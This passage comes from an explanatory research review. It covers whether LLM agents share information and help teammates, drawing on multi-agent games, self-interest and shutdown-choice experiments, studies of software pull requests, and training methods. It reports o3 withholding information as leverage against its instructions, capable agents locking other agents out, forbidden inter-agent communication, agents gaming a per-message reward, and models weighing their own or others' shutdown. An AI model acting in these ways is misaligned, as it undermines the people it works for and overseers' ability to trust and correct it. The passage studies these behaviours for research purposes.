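| o3 | 60% | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 6% | 30% | 14% |

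Because a task needs four pieces, withholding can do more harm than the share of answered requests suggests. If each request had a 60% chance of being answered, as with o3, an agent would get all four pieces on the first attempt only 13% of the time. At 95%, it would get them 81% of the time. But agents can ask again, and GPT-5-mini finished more than twice as many tasks as o3 despite answering fewer requests.

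### Separating unwillingness from lack of skill

In the version with automated requests, software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, which tests whether agents are willing to share. The version with automated replies tests how well they do the rest of the job.

Automating the requests did not help o3, which completed 15% of the ceiling, compared with 17% before. Automating the replies raised this to 95%. The model could do its own part of the job, but its teammates, which were copies of itself, did not reliably send what it needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, did well when software made the requests but badly when it had to make them itself.

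Agents also wrote private notes before acting. In 39% of o3's notes, Yadav and colleagues found explicit mentions of withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such mentions in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

An agent that expects to trade has some reason to bargain, because it may earn more by withholding a piece. Sending the piece leaves its revenue unchanged only if withholding it would not affect what others send back. Bargaining still disobeys the instruction to maximise the group's revenue, but o3 may have been pursuing its own revenue, and not just indifferent to everyone else's.

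A low score on the test for unwillingness can have other causes. When software made the requests, o3-mini's performance fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%, although it had answered about 95% of requests in the normal game and almost never wrote about withholding. The automated requests may have overwhelmed it. The agents had nearly twice as many messages to handle, and they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they held every piece, down from 95%.

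The same problem affects the result for o3. When requests were automatic, it submitted only 43% of the tasks it could have. Submitting them all would have brought it to roughly 36% of the ceiling, still far below 95%, so missing replies seem to explain most, but not all, of its shortfall.

### A bonus, three rules and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the normal game. One paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, 10% of a task's value. Another gave the agents the best policy as three rules: request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. The last hid the other agents' revenue from each agent, along with public notices and its own earlier notes. The table again shows completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

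| Model | Normal game | Sharing bonus | Explicit rules | Hidden revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 67% | 82% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 67% | 77% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 33% | 37% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 49% | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 7% | 10% | 12% |

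The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. The 10% bonus was also larger than it sounds, because a task needs four pieces and the senders could together earn up to $4,000 from it. But o3 answered only 69% of requests with the bonus, up from 60% without it. A selfish agent that is indifferent to sharing should answer every request if it gets any bonus for doing so. Perhaps o3 still hoped to gain more by bargaining, or failed to keep up with its messages.

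The bonus did not clearly harm models that already shared freely, though psychologists who study crowding out might expect it to. Claude Sonnet 4 answered fewer requests with the bonus (75% instead of 88%), but its output, which varied a lot between runs, hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished slightly more tasks with the bonus and sent more unrequested pieces. Because the bonus was never withdrawn, the experiment could not show whether it had any lasting effect.

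Yadav and colleagues conclude that bonuses help models that are unwilling to share, while explicit rules help those that lack skill. The results for o3 fit this conclusion well, but GPT-5-mini gained more from the rules than from the bonus, even though it seemed unwilling to share when software made the requests. One of the rules tells agents to send what others request, so it could change an agent's willingness as well as its skill.

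Hiding revenue helped GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, perhaps because a visible scoreboard made the game look like a contest. But the agents also lost their earlier notes, so it's unclear which change mattered.

### Prompted payoffs and trained rewards

These payoffs existed only in the prompt. Earning revenue did not change the models' weights, so the experiment shows how already trained models respond to a description of incentives. If a developer used the same bonus as a reward in training, the updates would reinforce sharing directly, even if the prompt didn't mention the bonus.

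The study also doesn't show why o3 withheld information, because it did not test o3 before and after RL. RL on task rewards may have caused it, or a prompt about revenue and departments may have led o3 to imitate the business negotiations in its training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shared the most, so heavy use of RL does not reliably stop models from helping when they lose nothing by it.

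Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between cooperation and general capability, which they measured by how people rate the models' answers in blind comparisons. The estimate was 0.16, but with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, so there could be a strong relationship in either direction. Still, a more capable model can do much worse than a weaker one from the same company, as o3 did compared with o3-mini.

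### Newer models

The largest recent test, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), placed 19 models in small teams where a scripted teammate caused some difficulty. To separate teamwork from ability, it scored each model only on tasks that the model could solve alone when it had all the facts. More capable models still generally scored higher, and general capability predicted much of a model's overall score, but models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points.

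The initiative part of the test comes closest to measuring unrewarded help. The team needs something that is nobody's job, such as support for a struggling colleague, and nobody asks the model to act. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 73% of these tests on average, while the open models passed 16%. A model that fails may not have noticed the need, so this gap probably reflects skill as well as willingness. Raising the models' reasoning effort improved their initiative scores by 8.4 points on average, whereas some reasoning models tend to contribute less in public goods games.

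*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would share information without being told to. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each was scored only on its own predictions. Each agent could test eight inputs per function, so if all five pooled their results, each would have up to 40. The prompt said that a message board was available, but did not mention other agents or suggest posting anything.

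The table compares ten of the twelve models that both studies tested:

| Model | Messages posted per run (five agents) | Initiative tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 55% |
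| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never posted on the board, but when it could see that it was part of a team, it took the initiative about as often as Gemini 4 Argon. Not posting is therefore weak evidence that it was unwilling to help, since it may not have thought that anyone else was there.

Much of the posting looks like an exchange from which both sides expect to gain. Eichhorn and colleagues gave Sol's agents 16 test inputs per function and varied whether the agents were working on the same functions. Before reading one another's messages, the five agents together posted about as often in both cases (3.6 and 3.4 messages per run). Afterwards, they posted 31.8 messages when their functions matched and 7.7 when they didn't. Access to the board raised Argon's average score from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

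Claude Fable 5.1 came closer to helping without getting anything in return. Its agents mostly solved their tasks alone and then posted a summary, when a reply could no longer improve their own score, but these summaries often went unread.

Agents that try to help can also fail to share important facts. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups' errors arose either because agents did not share decisive facts or because their teammates gave those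 facts too little weight.

More capable models did better in that test, but Anthropic found that capability did not reliably make agents considerate. In another experiment, agents received conflicting instructions about the same software, and some of the most capable models locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

### Help at the helper's own expense

Despite the failures in these tests, agents sometimes help even when it could lower their own score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that separately scored OpenAI agents helped one another during an incident in July 2026, some at the risk of failing their own tasks. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), agents helped peers in ways their own tasks did not require, but stopped when short of turns unless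 the prompt asked them to help.

Agents helped less when turns were scarce, as the multitask model predicts when helping competes with rewarded work. The same agent might therefore look generous or selfish depending on how many turns a test allows.

In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group pay into a fund to avoid a possible shared loss. If there is no risk of a loss, paying in benefits no one. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that most of the five models tested still paid about their fair share at zero risk. When asked separately, several correctly said which choice was better, but they still paid. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of these payments. The agents may have been following an idea of what a good group member does, with little attention to whether it helped.

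### Where the habit might come from

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI proposes that its agents' unprompted collaboration was due to "generalization from multi-agent training". On this account, the agents learned to collaborate on tasks where they were supposed to work together, then kept doing it on tasks where they were supposed to work alone.

Training on a shared reward could teach an agent to help even when helping lowers its own score. Suppose five agents train together, each scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each is rewarded with the sum of all five scores. By helping, an agent lowers its own chance of success by 30 percentage points but raises each of the other four agents' chances by 10. The expected total rises by 0.1, so training reinforces helping. If the developer later scores the agents separately, helping lowers the helper's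 expected score by 0.3, but an agent with a strong enough habit of helping might still do it.

OpenAI has not said whether its multi-agent training used a shared reward like this one. Avalon-M1 used a shared reward, and its agents offered each other more help as training went on, but always within a team that gained from the help.

OpenAI also found that forbidden communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This fits the company's explanation, but the communication may also have increased because reading others' discoveries can help an agent earn more reward itself. That would explain why agents look for messages better than it explains why they leave useful ones. Comparing the model with a second copy trained on the same tasks without group work could distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report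 such a test.

If group training matters this much, older models should collaborate less readily. Epoch AI observed in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) that many multi-agent systems still relied on elaborate prompts, and expected this to change. Yadav and colleagues tested models from 2025. A lack of group training might be one reason why o3 bargained with its teammates while newer OpenAI models share readily, although the tasks were also very different.

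Agents may instead help because they treat a message from another agent as an instruction. Developers train models to follow instructions in their input, and a peer's request can look much like a user's. OpenAI lists the adoption of goals from other agents as a separate pattern in the July incident. If this explanation is right, help should depend on who asks and how firmly, whereas if group training produced the habit, help should depend more on how much the group gains.

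Another experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues gives some evidence that requests prompt agents to communicate. They removed the message board and left a shared folder that the prompt did not mention. No agent tried to communicate when the folder was empty, but when it contained a note from an invented agent asking others to share their data, Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run that gave them four or eight test inputs per function.

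Obedience can't be the only explanation, though. Agents wrote more when their tasks overlapped and less when they had plenty of test inputs of their own, so they seem to have considered how useful an exchange would be to them. Of GPT-6 Luna's 150 agents, 149 came across the note, and all of them ignored it. The note also revealed that someone else was there, which may have influenced agents more than the request did. A note that only introduced its author would have tested this.

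A third possibility is that copies of a model help each other because they have the same goals. An agent that wants a problem solved may not mind which copy solves it. But copies don't always help each other, since the o3 agents that withheld information were copies too. That fact wasn't in their prompt, and they might have behaved differently if they had known it.

Finally, a model may value other agents' success for its own sake. A model with this motive would help a stranger with different goals, even in secret and with no prospect of a favour in return. A model could have several of these motives at once, and they often lead to the same act, so we can't tell them apart by counting helpful acts.

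### Choosing between two agents' interests

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) describes an experiment in which the motives should lead to different choices. A model reads that it is one of many agents that earn credits by completing tasks. Each agent pays 10 credits per round for upkeep and is shut down if its balance falls below zero. The model then chooses between two packages, each of which assigns work and credits to itself and one other agent.

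There were four kinds of choice:

- **Credits.** The model could take some credits for itself or give 40 to the other agent. If it would take 40 but give way at anything less, it values both agents' credits equally.
- **Its own survival.** The model had 9 credits. It could earn 1 more, just enough to survive the round, or give the other agent 10,000 and be shut down.
- **The other agent's survival.** The positions were reversed. The model could take 100 credits and let the other agent be shut down, or let it earn the 1 credit it needed.
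- **Pleasant work.** Both agents earned the same, but the model could give up some of the tasks it preferred so that the other agent could have more of them.

Perrault and Wilder first measured which tasks a model preferred. GPT Sol 5.6, for example, would give up credits to label data instead of tutoring. Preferred tasks, unlike credits, have little later use, so giving them away is better evidence of concern for the other agent.

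They also varied how the prompt described that agent. In some versions, the agent was the model's own "continuation" or "fork", both described as having the same weights and context. In others, it was a copy with a different history, or a different model, sometimes one with similar goals or similar capabilities. In one version, it was an unknown model that had mostly spent its spare resources on video games.

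In the baseline condition, the other agent would never learn of the choice. In the public condition, future partners could see it, so a generous model might benefit later. In the repeated-evaluation condition, the prompt said that the scenario was part of training and that each model's reward was its own average number of credits.

If a model becomes more generous when its choices are public, some of its generosity must be strategic. If it treats a "fork" differently from a "continuation", strategy can't easily explain the difference, because the two are equally useful partners. A preference for partners with similar goals is ambiguous. The model might place more value on their welfare, or it might help them because they are likely to spend their credits on its own goals.

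### Three models with different motives

Perrault and Wilder tested GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. In the baseline, Sol and Fable differed sharply:

| Choice | GPT Sol 5.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value the other agent's credits as highly as its own | For a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals | For nearly every partner |
| Accept its own shutdown to enrich the other agent | Often for a continuation, almost never for anyone else | For nearly every partner |
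| Let the other agent be shut down for 100 credits | Often for a continuation or a model with similar capabilities, usually less than half the time for others | Rarely, but more often for the one that played video games |
| Give up preferred tasks | About half the time for a continuation, less for others | Nearly always |

Sol acted as if only the combined credits of itself and its continuation mattered, and would let either be shut down to increase the total. When its choices became public, it gave other agents more credits and more of the preferred tasks, but did no more to protect their survival. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol has some real concern for agents it regards as very close to itself, but helps others mainly for strategic reasons.

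The first part of that conclusion depends on what "itself" means. If Sol regards its continuation as the same agent, giving it 10,000 credits is not a sacrifice. The fork had the same weights and context, yet Sol almost never accepted shutdown for it, so Sol's choice seems to have depended mostly on the word "continuation".

GLM behaved much like Sol. It showed some concern for the survival of every kind of partner, and making its choices public hardly changed this. It did, however, give less similar models more credits and preferred tasks when its choices were public.

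Publicity made little difference to Fable, which was already generous to nearly everyone. Perrault and Wilder infer that Fable helps mostly for reasons other than expected returns. The video-game result complicates this inference. Fable may care less about an agent it disapproves of, or it may see no value in credits that go towards games. Under the researchers' own rules, a change of this kind can't show which explanation is right.

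The repeated-evaluation condition is the most relevant to task rewards. When the prompt stated that only a model's own credits counted towards its reward, Sol and GLM became much less generous, and Fable began to favour its own copies over other models. These changes required no further training. A model may therefore withhold help when it recognises that a task is scored individually, but still help in ordinary work where nobody mentions a score.

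### How far to trust stated motives

Perrault and Wilder also checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the motives that their choices implied. For GLM, whose full reasoning was available, most of the changes in behaviour came from responses that mentioned the relevant motive, such as reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and the summaries for Sol did not reflect several clear shifts in behaviour. The private notes in the costless-sharing experiment should therefore be read with caution. They make it more plausible that o3 was bargaining deliberately, but a model could use leverage without ever mentioning it.

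The scenario was also plainly artificial. In the baseline, GLM mentioned a test or simulation in 19% of sampled responses and Fable in 4%. When the prompt called the scenario an evaluation, these rates rose only to 46% and 29%, so responses evidently don't always mention what the model has recognised. Some of Fable's generosity may have come from predicting how a good AI should answer.

Perrault and Wilder found that changing the framing could greatly alter what the models did, and they present the results mainly as a demonstration of the method. They tested only finished models, so even if they identified a motive correctly, their tests can't show which stage of training produced it.

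## Documentation, handoffs and questions in software work

Open-source software projects show how agents behave in ordinary work, where nobody offers them credits or threatens to shut them down. An agent submits its code changes as a pull request, and a human maintainer decides whether to merge them. If agents neglect whatever their training did not reward, their code should often pass the existing tests but lack the documentation or new tests that later developers need.

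### What reviewers find in code that passes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of such omissions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts. The researchers read 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge.

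| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time a whole task took.

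Three of the four passing runs had poor documentation, but with so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Documentation was about as poor in the failing runs. RL on test results pushes against documentation only if documented attempts pass less often, and there is no sign of that here. However, this comparison is across different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. It also can't show whether the model wrote more documentation before RL.

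Both projects have hundreds of contributors and require more documentation than most, so an agent that documents its work well enough for a small project could fail here. METR also suggests that each fault might be easy to fix on its own, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. If a reminder were enough, the agent would be able to document its work but would not reliably do so unprompted.

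METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers more models and compares them with people. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

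Even on this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Neglected documentation explains only part of this gap, perhaps a small part. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write them, and the researchers had removed leftover debugging files. Poor documentation could count only under "code quality", which also covered verbose code and bad style. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments.

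The differences between models don't suggest that agents steadily take less care over unrewarded work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, although GPT-5 did much worse on this measure than Anthropic's models. If more RL on tests always made agents more careless about everything else, the newer Claude model should have had lower code quality. But its developer may have started to reward code quality, or the newer model may simply be better at writing code.

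### Who writes the documentation

Agents may write a lot of documentation when it is the task. *AIDev* (2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026), Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues used part of this collection to compare agents with people and found 1,478 documentation pull requests by agents and 519 by people.

However, the collection has far more pull requests by agents. The researchers started with 33,596 by agents and 6,618 by people, so documentation made up 7.8% of the human ones. They then dropped the agents' work in less popular projects, so documentation's share of the agents' pull requests was at least 4.4% but could be much higher. These counts don't show which group documents more for the amount of work it does.

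A pull request labelled as documentation is also a poor measure of unrewarded help, because in many cases a person had probably asked the agent to write the documentation. The coding agent in the three-agent project instead chooses whether to explain a bug fix when nobody has asked it to.

Yamasaki and colleagues found that 29.0% of the agents' documentation pull requests changed no documentation file, compared with 16.6% of the human ones. The agents may have mislabelled their work more often, but the researchers identified documentation files by name and location, so a pull request that only improved code comments would also count as changing none.

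People rarely undid what agents had written. They edited 119 files after an agent had, and deleted nothing in 41 of them. In files where the agent had added more lines than the person deleted, an average of 87% of the agent's lines remained. This could mean that the documentation was good, or that nobody read it closely. The second explanation is quite plausible, because *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review.

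Rejections are hard to interpret too. The same paper cites Peralta and colleagues, who found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. It also cites Rahman and Shihab, who followed code after it entered a project. Developers changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but when they did, they were more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs. Perhaps people avoid building on code they find hard to understand, but the agents may just as well have worked on parts of the projects that seldom need adapting.

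Results from this collection mostly describe a few products from 2025. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) gives a breakdown by agent of the 33,596 pull requests, which date from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% and Anthropic's Claude Code about 1%.

### Failing to ask and failing to tell

Pull requests seldom preserve the messages that agents send each other, so researchers who study handoffs rely on transcripts. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. Two of these, not asking for clarification when it is needed and keeping important information from a teammate, are close to the acts in the three-agent example.

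In the latest version of the paper, which covers 1,642 transcripts, failing to ask made up 6.8% of all recorded failures and withholding information made up 0.85%. In an earlier version, which covered about 200 transcripts, the shares were 11.65% and 1.66%. In both versions, failing to ask was seven or eight times as common as withholding information.

Withholding may be more common than these figures suggest, because a reader can spot it only if they know that the agent had the information and that a teammate needed it. The systems also ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.

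Cemri and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the systems' design. One system, ChatDev, imitates a software company in which agents with fixed roles work through fixed stages. An agent in such a system may have no chance to ask a question when it needs the answer. Better role descriptions and a different structure improved ChatDev's results, but many failures remained.

Training can make agents better at asking for clarification without making them share more information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the same 14 categories to conversations between small open models. After training, agents less often ignored a teammate's input or went ahead without clarification, but they withheld information in 18.7% of conversations, compared with 18.5% before. These figures can't be compared with the 0.85%, which is a share of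 failures rather than of conversations. Developers who want agents to both ask and share may therefore have to measure each separately.

Other problems can arise when each agent keeps its own records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems in the earlier taxonomy had a common workspace and a central coordinator. It lists failures among agents with private information, including sending a request to the wrong agent and submitting a result while a request is still open. In the second case, the teammate might have been willing to answer.

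### Two agents on the same code

Agents often cooperate badly even when their own success depends on it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible, but they usually affect the same parts of the code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. If the changes can't be merged, both agents fail.

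Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent writing both features succeeded about twice as often.

On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected because one bad contribution can spoil the whole result. If each agent did its part correctly 83% of the time, independently of the others, two agents would succeed 69% of the time, three 57% and four 47%. The actual rates fell faster, which suggests that coordination also became harder with more agents.

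The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages to each other. This reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code would use.

The number of questions would also be a poor measure of cooperation. Pairs that avoided merge conflicts sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs that had conflicts. The researchers think that agents ask more questions once they are in trouble. Planning early was more useful. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, and in 51.5% otherwise.

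To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner were not doing it.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it was finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- In 26%, communication broke down. In one run, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer.

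Selfishness probably doesn't explain most of this. The result depends on both features working together, so an agent that ignores its partner's question or breaks a promise endangers its own feature. A better explanation is that the agents lack skill, or lack practice because developers train most models to work alone.

Khatua and colleagues suggest another explanation that involves training. Developers teach models not to believe claims they can't check, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent in this test can't see its partner's copy of the code, so it has to take the partner's word. If this explanation is right, training models to be skeptical has made them less willing to trust a partner, and the task reward need not be involved. The researchers did not test this idea. Some pairs did divide the work clearly or negotiate a common design without prompting,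 so the models have at least some of the necessary skill.

### Two halves of a maze

A simpler task makes it easier to separate cooperation from technical ability. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models small mazes to solve. In one condition, a model worked alone with two maps, each hiding about half the squares. In another, two copies of the model received one map each and had to agree on every move. Both conditions gave the same information, so a lower score in the second reflects the difficulty of working together.

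The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest path and b is how far from the goal the agents stopped. If the shortest path has eight steps and they stop two steps short, they score 0.75.

Nearly all the models scored lower in pairs than alone. About half could solve complete mazes almost perfectly by themselves, but their scores in pairs varied widely. GPT-5 scored 0.99, o3 0.88, GPT-4.1 0.55, Claude Sonnet 4 0.48 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.39. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's losses came from pairs that explored the maze separately, which the automatic scoring couldn't handle.

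The weaker models often failed to share the information they had. Many of the smaller ones asked about one square at a time and never described their map. o3 typically began by explaining its coordinates, listing what it could see and asking for the squares it needed. When o3 wrote just the first message and GPT-4.1-mini took over, the pair did much better than two copies of GPT-4.1-mini alone. GPT-4.1-mini could evidently cooperate once it had an example to follow, so its failure without one was mostly a lack of skill.

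In the simulated company, o3 often withheld information, but in the maze it volunteered information at once. The company credited each sale to a single agent, while the two agents in the maze could only succeed together. So o3 seems able to share information, and whether it does so seems to depend on how a task divides the credit. The tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of agents and messages.

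GPT-5 cooperated almost perfectly in the maze but succeeded in only about a quarter of the *CooperBench* tasks, partly because writing two features is hard even for one agent. But an agent that can share a map may not be able to explain a software design to another agent, so tests on simple tasks could overestimate how well agents will cooperate on real software.

### Asking for help and admitting defeat

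The clearest before-and-after evidence in this area is about whether models admit that they can't answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard RL reduced how often the models declined to answer, in some cases by 80% or more, and they confidently made up answers instead.

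The way RL scores attempts is a likely explanation. Ordinary training problems all have an answer, so only a correct answer earns 1, and declining to answer earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. GRPO therefore discourages declining whenever another attempt at the same problem succeeds. The model learns to always answer, and does so even when no answer exists.

Results from Song and colleagues support this account. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, the models largely went back to declining to answer when they should, and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. This is better evidence for the effect of a reward than most comparisons of released models, because the researchers changed the training itself.

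Despite this result, RL may not remove every kind of unrewarded help. Training discouraged declining to answer because an attempt that declined could not succeed. It would not discourage a design note in this way if the note did not affect the tests. The result is more relevant to a coding agent that meets an unclear instruction. If its training tasks include no human who can reply, stopping to ask gets no reward, while a guess sometimes passes the tests. Such an agent could learn to guess, though the mathematics experiment did not test this.

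Training can also improve an agent's questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) used RL to teach a model when and what to ask. Its questions were about 10 tokens long at first and often too vague to be useful, but they became longer and more complete during training. The reported gain in completeness is better evidence of improvement than the added length, since longer questions aren't necessarily better.

Asking good questions does not always require an agent to give up some of its own work. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared an assistant trained to clarify with its base model in a study with human participants. Per round, the trained assistant used 131 more tokens in what it wrote to the person but 1,551 fewer in its private reasoning, or 1,420 fewer overall. Its results also matched the intended reference more closely. In terms of the multitask model,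 asking and solving supported each other, so k was negative. An agent under a length penalty would then have a reason to ask, if someone was there to answer.

### Tracing an omission to a reward

None of the studies of pull requests or released models can show that task rewards caused the agents to leave things out. Companies mostly keep their training rewards secret, and outsiders rarely have a copy of the model from before RL. METR expected agents to do better at work that software can score, because such scoring has become popular in training, and its results fit that expectation. The same results could also occur if the model had learned from code with little documentation, or if its instructions mentioned only the bug.

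Company reports have so far provided little of the missing evidence. Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents used models that had already finished training, and OpenAI has not published the reward it used in its multi-agent training.

Even when an agent's reward is published, the cause of its behavior may be unclear. If the KwaiKAT Team's coding agent left a bug fix undocumented, the cause could be the test score or the team's preference for small patches.

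## Ways to train or prompt for cooperation

A developer can try to improve handoffs without first finding out why an agent omits them. They can reward the helpful act, reward what the act achieves, train the model to be more considerate in general, or build the act into the workflow so the agent can't skip it. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these remedies, but the tasks were too different for the results to be used to rank them.

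### Rewards for useful messages

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (October 2026) rewards individual messages. The researchers built a training task in which a program can calculate the value of each message. A team of two to four agents has to choose the best of four options. A table rates each option as poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1) on five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only part of the table, so the agents have to share what they know.

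The program works out how likely the correct option looks to each agent, given what that agent has seen and heard. If this probability is P, the agent's "surprisal" is −log₂ P, which is 2 bits when P is 1/4 and 1 bit when P is 1/2. A message is worth the amount by which it lowers the listeners' total surprisal. The program multiplies this by 0.7, because each listener normally has a 30% chance of missing a message, and subtracts 0.01 per statement for the listeners' time. With two listeners, a single statement earns:

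| Statement | Reward |
|---|---|
| A true rating that raises P from 1/4 to 1/2 for both listeners | 0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39 |
| A true rating that both listeners already know | −0.01 |
| A true rating that makes the correct option look worse for now | −0.01 |
| An invented rating that happens to favour the correct option | −0.05 |

An agent that asks a question earns the value of a truthful answer, up to 2 bits, even if nobody replies. It loses 0.10 if it asks for something it already knows or ignores a question it could answer. Agents also state privately which option they would choose, and they earn more if their choice and arithmetic fit the information they have received. This gives them a reason to use what their teammates say.

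GRPO normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but here each statement's tokens get only that statement's reward. Rewarding a useful fact therefore doesn't reinforce the padding around it.

The researchers tested three trained models on seven new tasks, such as answering questions from documents held by different agents. For comparison, they trained other copies in the same environment and rewarded them only for the team's final result. The table gives average scores over the seven tasks.

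| Model | Before training | Reward for the team's result | Rewards for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Agents trained only on the team's reward also had a reason to share information, so their smaller gains suggest that problems with credit assignment limited their improvement. But some of the difference may come from the rewards for private answers, which train agents to use information better rather than to share more of it.

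In one group-decision task, agents disclosed more of their private facts after training, with the share rising from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. But the share of conversations in which an agent withheld information did not fall. These results are compatible because an agent that reveals more facts may still withhold one that matters.

### Rewards that agents can exploit

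An agent that earns a reward for helping may find a way to earn it without helping. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game in which agents earned a reward of 0.02 for each message they sent during certain phases. They learned to send duplicate messages, and also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Both habits became more common late in training. The researchers conclude that the exploit had spread to a similar but unrewarded act. Their evidence is that the two habits grew together, which could also happen if training made the model more repetitive in general.

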